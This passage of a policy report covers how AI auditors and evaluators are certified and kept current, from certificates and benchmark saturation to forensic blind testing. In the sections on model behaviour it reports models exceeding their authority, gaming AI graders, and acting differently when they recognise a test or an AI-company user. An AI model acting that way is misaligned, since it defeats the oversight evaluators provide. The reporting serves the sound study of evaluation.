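A register can be useful before standards exist. It would record who sells AI audits, what methods they claim to use, and what complaints are made about them, which would help people write standards. The greater danger is that buyers will mistake registration for proof of quality. Auditors must display their registration number on all their advertising, but only the agency's website has to explain that registration is not an endorsement. The Chamber's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat registration as evidence of competence, but a weaker reason to have no register.

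### Where regulators could add education hours

Regulators would not always need a new law to require continuing education.

| Measure | Who must be competent | How they show it | Whether they must show it again | Who can remove them | Where education hours could go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 1405 | The audit team as a whole | The firm judges its own team | No | The state agency; accountants' cases go to their board | Competence standards adopted by the agency |
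| California SB 813 | The organisation and its technical staff | An application to the agency | Yearly report, but no renewal | The state agency | The definition of "sufficient technical expertise" |
| Illinois SB 315 | The audit firm | The developer judges before hiring | Only if the developer asks | Nobody, beyond the developer's choice | An amendment, or the developer's contract |
| White House accord | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | The company that hires them | Standards agreed by the companies |
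| EU AI Act, notified bodies | The organisation and its staff | Assessment by a national authority | The body must continue to meet the requirements | The national authority | The authority's checks on staff knowledge |
| UK roadmap | Individual practitioners | A future certificate | Undecided | Undecided | The certificate's renewal rules |

SB 813 offers the simplest route to requiring recertification. The agency could treat an IVO's expertise as sufficient only if its lead evaluators hold a certificate that they must renew, and then ask for proof in the yearly report. It could set this rule when it first publishes its criteria, by 1 January 2028, before it has designated any organisation under easier criteria. Accounting firms that wanted to become IVOs would have to meet the same criteria, because only AB 1405 makes an exception for accountants.

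Under AB 1405, the agency would have to decide whether to set training hours for each person or for the team. If each member of a six-person team needed 20 hours a year, the total would be 120 hours, some of it spent on material the specialists already know. If the team could share the hours, one member might take all the courses. As a compromise, the agency could require each person to take current training only in the subject they cover, so that the person testing a model's safeguards would study new attacks and the person reviewing governance records would study changes in the law.

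Illinois would probably need to amend its law to require continuing education for AI auditors, since the act gives the state's emergency management agency no specific power to set auditor qualifications. The agency must publish a report by 1 January 2029, and every year after that, which can recommend changes to the act. By the time the first report is due, developers should have hired auditors for at least one round, and the agency will have copies of any completed audit reports. It could compare the auditors' qualifications with the quality of their reports before recommending how many hours, if any, to require.

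## AI audit certificates that already require yearly hours

An agency that set training hours for AI auditors could build on private certificates that already expire unless the holder keeps learning. ISACA, a global association for information-technology auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA). The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) certifies AI governance professionals. PECB, which certifies people against international standards, has a certificate for lead auditors of AI management systems (the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI). Of the three, only ISACA sets a minimum for every year, while IAPP counts hours over two years and PECB over three.

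### Entry requirements and exams

ISACA designed the AAIA for people who are already auditors. Candidates need an active credential, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) or an accountancy qualification, but they do not need experience auditing AI systems. Accountants must also work in information-technology auditing or advice. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. Candidates take it at a test centre or at home under remote supervision.

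PECB asks for more experience. Its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* requires a lead auditor to have five years of professional work, two of them in AI management, and 300 hours of auditing. PECB checks this against a CV and references. Its exam, also multiple choice, lasts three hours, and the pass mark is 70 percent.

Someone who has tested AI models for ten years but never qualified as an auditor could not get the AAIA, and would probably fall short of PECB's 300 hours.

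### What counts as an hour

ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* requires at least 10 hours of education in AI each year and 30 over three years. Anyone who meets the yearly minimum will also meet the three-year total. ISACA counts 50 minutes as an hour, so the yearly minimum is eight hours and 20 minutes, less than nurses in California must complete.

AAIA holders must also keep their original credential active, which for a CISA holder means 120 hours over three years. Hours spent on AI can count toward both certificates if the activity suits both. A CISA holder might therefore add the AAIA without extra hours, as long as a quarter of the 120 are about AI.

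IAPP (2025) requires 20 credits, usually an hour each, in every two-year term. The same credit can count toward several certificates, and IAPP expects that people who hold more than one will rarely need 20 separate credits for each. Holders can carry over up to 10 surplus credits from the last six months of a term, which leaves as few as 10 to earn in the next two years.

PECB's total is much higher, at 90 hours over three years, but ordinary audit work counts toward it, so a full-time auditor could finish in less than three weeks. PECB also sets no yearly minimum, and its example of an acceptable record has 60 of the 90 hours in the third year.

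Some activities earn credit quickly. Under ISACA's *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, giving a two-hour talk earns 10 hours, a full year's requirement. A second delivery earns credit at the same rate, so on a literal reading an auditor could meet two years' requirements by giving the same talk twice. Writing five exam questions that ISACA accepts also earns 10 hours. IAPP gives 13 of the 20 credits it requires for attending one of its own training courses.

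The new ISACA policy tightens one rule by requiring all 30 AAIA hours to match the exam's published outline. ISACA will also stop giving credit for vendors' sales demonstrations, according to its *CPE Policy Changes for 2027*.

Neither ISACA nor IAPP lists everyday work as a qualifying activity, so people can renew their certificates without having audited anything. PECB lets auditors renew by repeating familiar work, without learning anything new. A better rule for AI auditors would require both audit work and new learning.

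### Proving the hours

ISACA audits a random sample of certificate holders every year. According to its *Annual CPE Audit*, a form signed by the holder's manager is sufficient proof of hours, but receipts, calendar invitations and slides are not. In June 2026, ISACA asked for evidence of hours completed in 2025 and set 7 August as the date for revoking the certificates of people who had not complied. Anyone whose certificate is revoked must pass the exam again.

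IAPP runs random audits every month but requests documents only for activities it did not organise. It removes credits that a holder cannot document, and permanently revokes the certificates of people who claim credit for something they did not take part in. A holder who is short of credits can make them up during the next two-year term, but the certificate is suspended until they do. PECB allows 12 months to make up a shortfall.

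Like the older professions' audits, these checks confirm attendance but not learning. ISACA also sets no limit on how much in-house company training it accepts. Staff at accounting firms have shared test answers in this kind of training.

None of the three issuers requires holders to retake the exam. IAPP lets them retake it instead of submitting credits, which gives confident practitioners a way to show that their knowledge is current. ISACA bars people from taking the AAIA exam while they hold the certificate.

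It is too early to tell whether the AAIA's renewal rules keep auditors competent. ISACA starts counting hours in the January after a person qualifies, so people who earned the certificate in 2025 will finish their first three-year period at the end of 2028.

### The standards behind the certificates

ISO/IEC 17024, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the main international standard for organisations that certify people, and it applies to any occupation. The current edition, *General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. It bases confidence in a certificate on an initial assessment and periodic reassessments.

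This edition came out in March 2026 and is the first revision since 2012, according to the American accreditor ANAB (2026). Another accreditor, IAS (2026), describes a 36-month transition, so many certificates will follow the 2012 edition for some time.

Under the 2012 edition, a certifying body must confirm at recertification that the person is still competent. When it decides how long a certificate lasts, it must consider, where relevant, how mature the field is, how fast the technology is changing and what harm an incompetent person could do. It must also consider several kinds of evidence, including examinations, interviews, on-site assessments, work records and professional development, but it need not use them all. The 2026 edition does not list recertification among its main changes, so its recertification rules are probably similar.

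AI auditing is a young field and its technology changes fast, so these criteria would seem to justify a term shorter than three years or a stronger check than attendance certificates.

An accreditor can check whether a certifying body follows ISO/IEC 17024, but sources conflict on whether one has done so for the AAIA. ISACA's 2025 candidate guide lists accreditation for four other ISACA certificates, including the CISA, but not for the AAIA. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, describes the AAIA as accredited. ISACA is more likely to be right about its own certificate, although the AAIA's status may have changed since the guide came out.

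According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, IAPP must keep its certification and training departments separate to maintain accreditation, and its instructors cannot see the exams. But accreditation covers particular certificates, so this does not establish that its AI governance certificate is accredited. PECB states that its scheme complies with the 2012 edition, which is a weaker assurance than an outside accreditor's approval.

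TRECCERT, another certifying body, announced in 2026 that ANAB had accredited its lead auditor certificate for AI management systems. ANAB confirmed this in the same announcement. TRECCERT describes the accreditation as the first of its kind in the world.

A separate standard covers the firms that audit companies' AI management systems. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, requires each auditor to have:

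- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- at least four years of full-time work in data protection or IT, and a year or more of work involving AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems of any kind, in the last five years
- current knowledge, maintained through professional development and further audits

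The standard sets no number of hours for this continuing development, but firms must be able to show current records of it. Audit experience must include supervised work, which is better evidence of competence than a course certificate. But this experience may have little to do with AI. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can substitute three information-security audits for three audits of AI management systems, presumably because few people have audited AI management systems.

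Accreditors check these firms partly by watching them work. In September 2025 UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, was observing audits of AI management systems in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven firms, including Desai's firm Schellman, were close to accreditation, and 12 more were applying.

| Certificate or standard | Term | Hours | Retest | Evidence of recent practice | Accreditor |
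| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISACA, AI audit | Three years | 10 a year, 30 in total | Not allowed while certified | None required | Sources conflict |
| IAPP, AI governance | Two years | 20 | Optional, instead of hours | None required | IAPP reports accreditation, but not clearly for this certificate |
| PECB, lead auditor | Three years | 90, which can include audit work | Not required | Audit work counts, but so does private study | PECB states its own compliance with ISO/IEC 17024 |
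| ISO/IEC 42006, auditors at certifying firms | No fixed term | 24 at the start, then no set number | Not required | Audits in the five years before selection, then continuing audits | National bodies such as UKAS accredit the firm |

### What the exams cover

These certificates mostly cover how organisations govern AI and how to audit that governance. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33 percent of the exam to governance and risk, 46 percent to AI operations and 21 percent to auditing tools and techniques. Testing techniques for AI are one of seven topics under operations, so if those topics have equal weight, about six of the 90 questions concern testing. Candidates pass on their total score, so someone could get all six wrong and still earn the certificate.

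ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the exam covers. Most involve assessing an organisation's arrangements, such as its privacy programme, incident handling or control over who can access systems. One is to check that algorithms and models fit business objectives, policies and procedures, but none mentions designing a test of a model. Yet according to research cited in ISACA's own article introducing the certificate, AI auditors need to understand the underlying models, data science, statistics and mathematics.

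PECB's exam has seven subject areas. Five cover auditing, one covers the requirements of the management standard, and one covers AI itself, at the level of distinguishing machine learning from deep learning and describing the stages of an AI system's life. Candidates also learn about sampling and technical verification, but as ways to gather evidence about a management system.

Suppose a company's policy is to test its chatbot for dangerous advice before every release, and the latest version gave none in response to 200 test prompts. An auditor with one of these certificates should be able to check that the company ran the test, that the right person approved the release and that the records are complete. An evaluator would also have to judge what the result means. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real conversations, 200 successes in a row would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence,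 with a failure rate as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5 percent

A chatbot with that failure rate and a million conversations a day would give dangerous advice in about 15,000 of them. The evaluator could learn very little from a test even if the company kept excellent records of it, so they would also need to check whether the prompts resembled what people actually type, whether the scoring software missed bad answers, and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

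Passing a management-system audit does not show that a company's AI products are safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the company's certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products. Auditors' certificates are still useful to people who audit companies' practices, since a skilled model tester may not know how to trace a claim through an organisation's records. But a buyer who sees "AI audit" on an auditor's certificate could easily assume that the holder can also test models.

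### Whether anyone can certify an AI evaluator

People who audit AI management systems already have published criteria, several bodies that certify them, and accreditors that check both those bodies and the firms the auditors work for. Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 statement that nobody can yet certify AI evaluators would be wrong if it included these auditors.

The statement applies much more strongly to people who design and interpret tests of models. None of the three certificates assesses that work in any depth. ISO/IEC 42006 requires only that an audit team collectively know about subjects such as bias, data quality and machine learning, so someone could meet all these requirements without having run an evaluation.

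Even for evaluators, Kalkar and colleagues somewhat overstate the lack of institutions. ISO/IEC 17024 can apply to any occupation and allows practical and observed examinations as well as written ones. ANAB already accredits organisations that certify people and others that run proficiency tests, including in forensic science. An evaluator's certificate could use the same accreditation system.

AI evaluators lack a certifying body with a defined job to examine. PECB based its exam on an analysis of the tasks that auditors of AI management systems perform. A similar analysis for evaluators would have to establish which tasks they share and what counts as doing them well, but Davis and colleagues found little agreement even on who carries out AI audits. Kalkar and colleagues suggest modelling an evaluator's certificate on IAPP's. That model would provide a certification term, a credit system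 and a procedure for checking records, but somebody would still have to write an exam in evaluation and find people qualified to mark it.

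## How quickly evaluation knowledge goes out of date

An exam for AI evaluators would need frequent revision, because a test of AI models can become much less useful within months. Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models' scores are near the maximum and so close together that researchers can no longer tell them apart.

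### From under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the most advanced AI models scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
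| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best models available | Under 1% | No score |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | OpenAI says its scores tripled |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported November's perfect score as the first by any model.

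Models can still improve on the standard setup, so a researcher quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) went too far in calling the benchmark "dead". But its designers misjudged how models would play. Before launch, they expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels.

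Earlier versions of the benchmark lasted longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles released in 2019, stayed below 20 percent until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24 percent and the 2026 winner scored 91 percent. Three versions of one famous benchmark with large prizes attached do not show how fast other tests age, and these versions measure reasoning, not safety.

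Saturation matters more when a test measures a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Evaluators can't use that test to find out whether the next model is better at hacking.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and classed 29 as highly saturated. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

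saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high. Suppose the best model gets 92 percent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 90 percent. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the researchers use the square root of the number of questions, so they treat this test as if it had only 100. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points and the index is 0.78, which means the test is saturated. If they counted all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the index would be practically zero.

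The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on a technical choice. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into five saturation bands, and when they counted every question, only 18 percent stayed in the same band, although the overall ranking of the benchmarks changed little.

Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5 percent were saturated, compared with 42.9 percent of those under two. The trend with age was not statistically significant, though age was among the more consistent predictors when the researchers analysed several factors together. Evaluators have to check the latest scores to know whether even a new test is still informative.

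### Methods change as well as benchmarks

Evaluators have long kept test questions secret so that models cannot memorise the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that secrecy is no longer enough, because developers can train a model on millions of generated puzzles that resemble the secret ones. Its evidence includes a Google model that used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the testers had not given it the code. The paper proposes making the secret tasks unlike any public ones. Akhtar and colleagues likewise found no sign that private tests resisted saturation better than public ones, but only four of the 60 tests they studied were private.

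Evaluators have also moved from sets of questions to long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. A program can mark an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle just by comparing the model's grid with the correct one. Evaluators mark an ARC-AGI-3 game by counting the model's moves on each level and comparing them with the median for people who completed that level. This requires much better data on human performance. Two people tried the original private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), whereas about 500 members of the public tested the games.

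Evaluators of agents must also decide what a model can keep in memory and which tools it can use. These decisions can affect scores more than reasoning effort does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7 percent on the standard setup at maximum effort.

Expert practice on which setup to use when scoring models changed within weeks. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in late July, OpenAI blamed the official setup for its model's low scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. By early September, ARC Prize had decided to publish scores from both kinds of setup. An evaluator who took a course on agent testing in June would not have learned about this dispute there.

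Knowledge of how models behave can go out of date with each release. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authority when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Old problems can also return. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra bad at working out what users want, a weakness he thought models no longer had. He also suspects that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will reward. If so, evaluators who use AI to mark their tests would need to check the marks. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so evaluators can be less sure that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

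### What evaluators say about keeping up

In the September 2026 Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed people who do this work. Jacob Steinhardt leads Transluce, which found in August that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI company.

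Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Steinhardt said that newer models don't show this, so evaluators can no longer detect it by reading the reasoning. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he told the magazine. Requiring evaluators to take courses more often would not yet help with this problem, because there is no known solution to teach.

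Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples do not help people anticipate new problems. They disagree about basic method, so an examiner could not fairly mark either view wrong.

Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If he is right, the audit team's knowledge can become incomplete when the developer starts doing a new kind of work, even if everything the auditors know is still correct.

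### What lasts

Some of what evaluators need to know changes very slowly. In September 2026, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different setups and acknowledges that the site's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, still a very large improvement. Readers could have avoided the error just by asking whether both models had taken the same test under the same conditions, a question scientists were asking long before language models existed.

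Statistical knowledge is also durable. In 2036, 200 safe answers in a row will still be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5 percent, even if nobody uses chatbots by then. The habit of reporting uncertainty is durable too. Akhtar and colleagues recommend it for benchmark scores, and they also recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test.

Evaluators also need to stay independent. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards both warned Krywko that evaluators who work inside an AI company may grow too friendly with its staff to criticise it. Financial auditors have faced the same risk for generations. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should not start with a preferred finding. They look to forensic science for safeguards because good intentions did not protect forensic experts from bias.

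Reporting rules last too, although the details change. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding limited to the version, setting and use that the evaluators examined. An evaluator who follows this rule will write a report that readers can still interpret after the model has changed.

### An illustration with half-lives

Suppose that half of a body of knowledge goes out of date every h years. The share that is still current after t years is:

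share still current = 2^(−t/h)

The half-lives in this table are invented to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Half-life (h) | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Two years | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| Five years | 87% | 76% | 66% |

To keep at least 80 percent of an evaluator's knowledge current, a certifying body would have to require an update about every four months if that knowledge has a half-life of one year, or about every 19 months if the half-life is five years.

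A single half-life is misleading when some knowledge lasts much longer than the rest. Suppose that half of what an evaluator knows concerns tools, benchmarks and particular models, with a half-life of one year, and the other half concerns statistics and experimental design, with a half-life of 20 years. After three years, about 51 percent of the total is still current, but 87.5 percent of the first half is out of date, compared with about 10 percent of the second. A refresher course on everything would therefore spend much of its time on knowledge that is still current.

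The formula assumes that knowledge goes out of date at a constant rate, that every piece matters equally, and that nothing becomes useful again. It also assumes that the evaluator learns nothing in the meantime, which is unlikely for someone who tests new models every month. On the other hand, it leaves out new subjects. Someone who learned to write question sets in 2023 might remember all of it and still not know how to test an agent.

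Benchmarks do not seem to follow the formula. If 42.9 percent became saturated within two years and the rest continued at the same rate, at least 75 percent would be saturated after five years, but Akhtar and colleagues found only 54.5 percent. Some tests probably saturate quickly while others remain unsaturated for years. The study also favoured benchmarks still in use, so it may have missed old ones that researchers had abandoned.

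Nobody has measured h for AI evaluation. To measure it, researchers would need an agreed list of what evaluators should know, a rule for deciding when an item is out of date, and several years of follow-up. The field has no such list, and even a single benchmark can be hard to classify. ARC-AGI-3, for example, had little use left on one setup but was still useful on another. A certifying body could start by keeping its old exam questions and asking experts every year which official answers are still right.

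### How long a certificate should last

The evidence supports a short recertification interval for knowledge of tools, benchmarks and model behaviour, even without a measured half-life. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies average about two months between model releases. A three-year certificate, the term that ISACA and PECB use, would therefore cover about 18 releases from each company. Someone certified in December 2023, before ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 existed, would only now have to renew. Kalkar and colleagues say that research is still needed on how often to update evaluators' methods.

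Developers also accept that testing has to keep changing. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an approach to testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

A year seems a reasonable maximum time between updates for the parts of evaluation knowledge that change fast. Even then, an evaluator's last update would be six months old on average, about as long as GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors took to go from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Extra updates after important releases or discoveries would help keep evaluators current between yearly updates.

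A full examination every year would be much harder to justify. It would repeatedly test statistics and experimental design, which hardly change, and it could drive people out of a small occupation. Doctors' knowledge seems to go out of date faster than surgeons' practical skill, which can improve with experience. A certifying body could therefore check evaluators' lasting skills every few years and keep the yearly update short. Evaluators who constantly test new models would learn little from the update, but it could be very useful to someone who is returning from a year's leave or has run the same test since qualifying.

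## Which features would transfer to AI evaluators

AI evaluators seem to need yearly updates and occasional skill checks, which somebody would have to run. Two proposals from 2026 describe how this could work. Kalkar and colleagues want individual evaluators to hold and renew a certificate. Brundage and colleagues want several levels of credential for people who audit the most advanced AI companies. Neither proposal specifies how many hours of continuing education to require.

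### What the proposals would require

Kalkar and colleagues call their credential the "Certified Evaluation Professional" and would model it on IAPP's certificate in AI governance. Their example for recertification is IAPP's certificate for privacy professionals, which lasts two years. Evaluators could specialise in a sector or region, and an independent accreditor would check the body that issued the certificates.

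Evaluators would also take proficiency tests, in which they work on a task with a known answer. Experienced evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply its methods and interpret the results. Where feasible, organisers would hide some tests among routine assignments to check whether evaluators work as well when they do not know they are being tested. They would follow ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of proficiency-test providers. An organisation could presumably meet that standard and still set a test that was too easy.

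The certificate would also affect who gets paid. AI companies would have to pay into a fund, and its administrator would accept an evaluation only if the evaluators held certificates for that kind of work and had followed their approved plan. An oversight body would re-examine some finished evaluations, choosing some at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. An IVO with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its designation.

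Brundage and colleagues would start with a basic credential covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, information security or biosecurity. The standard would rise over time, but the proposal sets no renewal period. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would accredit auditors and could fine them or revoke their credentials. A second auditor could check an audit by repeating it with the same access.

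Brundage and colleagues would let people without a certificate do limited jobs on an audit, such as technical analysis. But under a strict reading of Kalkar and colleagues' payment rule, one uncertified specialist could make a whole evaluation ineligible for payment.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to serve AI developers as well as schools, employers and others who use AI, while Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the leading developers. An exam written for one kind of work could leave out skills the other needs, such as interviewing teachers who use an AI tutor or checking whether someone could steal a model.

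### What each feature depends on

| Feature | What it needs | Whether AI evaluation has it | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit counting | Agreed subject matter | Only in part | A few hours, directed at gaps that a test has revealed |
| Accredited course providers | Teaching independent of AI companies | For statistics and research methods, but much less for new models | Independent control of the syllabus and marking, with company staff as guest teachers |
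| Regulator sign-off | A regulator able to judge competence | Not yet | A panel of evaluators and outside experts |
| Recent practice | Work that an outsider can inspect | Plenty of work, but much of it confidential | A work sample reviewed in confidence, or a published evaluation |
| Proficiency tests | Tasks with known answers | For planted flaws, but not for whether a model is safe | Discussion of cases where experts disagree |
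| Updates after events | Someone to decide which events matter | No agreed triggers | Notices from the certifying body |

### Credit hours without an agreed syllabus

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing or evaluating AI, setting standards or training auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed on how much of each a person needs and how to apply it. In June 2026, techUK reported that the field still had no agreed competency framework.

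*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that is being used in a Delphi exercise, a series of surveys to find out where experts agree. The surveys could produce some agreement on good practice, which course providers could then teach. How much of it each evaluator needs to know would still depend on the job. Research for the UK government found that people who audit governance rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge.

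Groves and colleagues therefore recommend certificates with separate tracks. One of their interviewees also pointed out that a certificate must be general enough to stay relevant as the field changes but "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all". Checking current methods more often than lasting skills would ease that tension.

A certifying body could require credit hours before anyone agrees on what evaluators should study, but evaluators might fill them with general talks about AI. Until a syllabus exists, it would be better to require few hours and choose each person's topics from their test results, since evaluators are unlikely to judge the gaps in their own knowledge much better than doctors do.

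### Courses that AI companies do not control

Universities can already teach statistics, experimental design and interviewing without help from AI companies. Courses on the newest models are harder to arrange because the companies know the most about them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and company staff often share social circles and beliefs about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". If people from these circles taught the courses, they might pass on the companies' blind spots along with their knowledge.

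Independent evaluation organisations could teach the courses instead, but many are small and could come to depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. An organisation whose main client is a developer might avoid awkward subjects without being asked, such as how to tell that a developer is withholding evidence.

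Medicine's ban on teaching by company employees would therefore be too strict for AI evaluation, but accepting any company course would be too lenient. A workable compromise would let a company's engineers explain how their system records its actions or handles long tasks, while an independent organisation chose the topics and did the marking. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose could pay for this. It would spend some of the companies' compulsory contributions on open grants for training, proficiency tests and reusable methods, and the companies would not vote on who received them.

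### Who could sign off an evaluator

A regulator must be able to recognise a bad evaluation before it can approve evaluators. California's agency can add competence standards for auditors, but it has never had to judge an evaluator. It would also have to compete with AI companies to hire people who can judge one.

Both proposals try to solve this by moving the work outside government. Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit because it could pay more than a government agency, though the government would give final approval to its standards. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that independence could protect an oversight body from salary caps and political changes. They point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering and computing degrees through expert review and has a formal appeals process.

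Groves and colleagues' interviewees generally wanted a government or national accreditor to support certification, but many thought their own organisation was best placed to run it. A government could deal with this by approving a certifying body's rules and checking its finances, while leaving decisions about individual evaluators to the body's experts. This takes much less technical knowledge than judging each evaluator.

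Sign-off would also be more reliable if it covered specific work. Kalkar and colleagues propose designating each IVO only for defined categories, so an IVO qualified to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess an AI system's hacking ability. Certificates for individuals could have similar limits.

### Recent work as evidence

Requiring recent practice would be easy to introduce, because most evaluators could list evaluations they had worked on. But a list wouldn't show how well they did the work. The 450 hours of practice required of British nurses have the same weakness, although patients and colleagues at least see nurses at work. An evaluator may work under a confidentiality agreement and produce a report that outsiders cannot read.

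A certifying body could ask for one piece of work from each renewal period, including the original plan, the analysis and the conclusion. A reviewer with permission to see confidential material would check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. This review would be easier if evaluators recorded a plan before testing and justified any later changes, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Academics could submit a published evaluation or an attempt to reproduce someone else's.

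This would favour people whose clients allow an outside review. A certifying body could ask developers to accept such reviews in their contracts, but a freelancer has little power to insist. A freelancer whose client refuses could take an extra proficiency test instead.

### Announced and hidden tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic science has used proficiency tests long enough to show how they go wrong. Firearms examiners, for example, compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. Accredited laboratories must test their staff regularly, usually with tests bought from a supplier, and the examiners know when they are being tested.

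*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that examiners make errors on 1 percent or less of these announced firearms tests. Suppliers generally make the tests easy for a competent examiner, and the president of one major supplier has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Laboratories need their staff to pass, so they have little reason to buy a harder test.

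A test in 2023 had very different results. Examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none did. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun. For the other three, 161 of 840 answers (19 percent) wrongly claimed a match. About a third of the answers correctly ruled out a match, and nearly half were "inconclusive". Excluding the inconclusive answers, the error rate would be 37 percent.

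Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. Bullets in some test kits also had clearer marks than those in others, and the supplier accepted either the right answer or "inconclusive". Scurich and Albright argue that problems like these make it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the examiner or the test.

The Houston Forensic Science Center uses hidden tests as well as the announced ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center introduced the hidden tests in areas from toxicology to fingerprints. Staff in a separate quality division make mock evidence, package it like the real thing and submit it through the normal process. In firearms, they aim for about 5 percent of the usual caseload, or one case a month.

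*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 blind test cases. The examiners never claimed a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But they called 225 of 529 comparisons (43 percent) inconclusive, even though the test makers knew the answer. The paper gives this figure as 40.3 percent because it counts all 558 conclusions it analysed. When the bullets or cartridge cases came from different guns, the examiners called the comparison inconclusive 74 percent of the time.

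The examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons between different guns, but their true false-match rate could be as high as 2.1 percent if the comparisons were independent, by the same calculation as for the chatbot's 200 safe answers. The real uncertainty is larger because the same item could appear in several comparisons. A second examiner also checked every conclusion, so the results reflect the laboratory's procedures more than any one person's skill.

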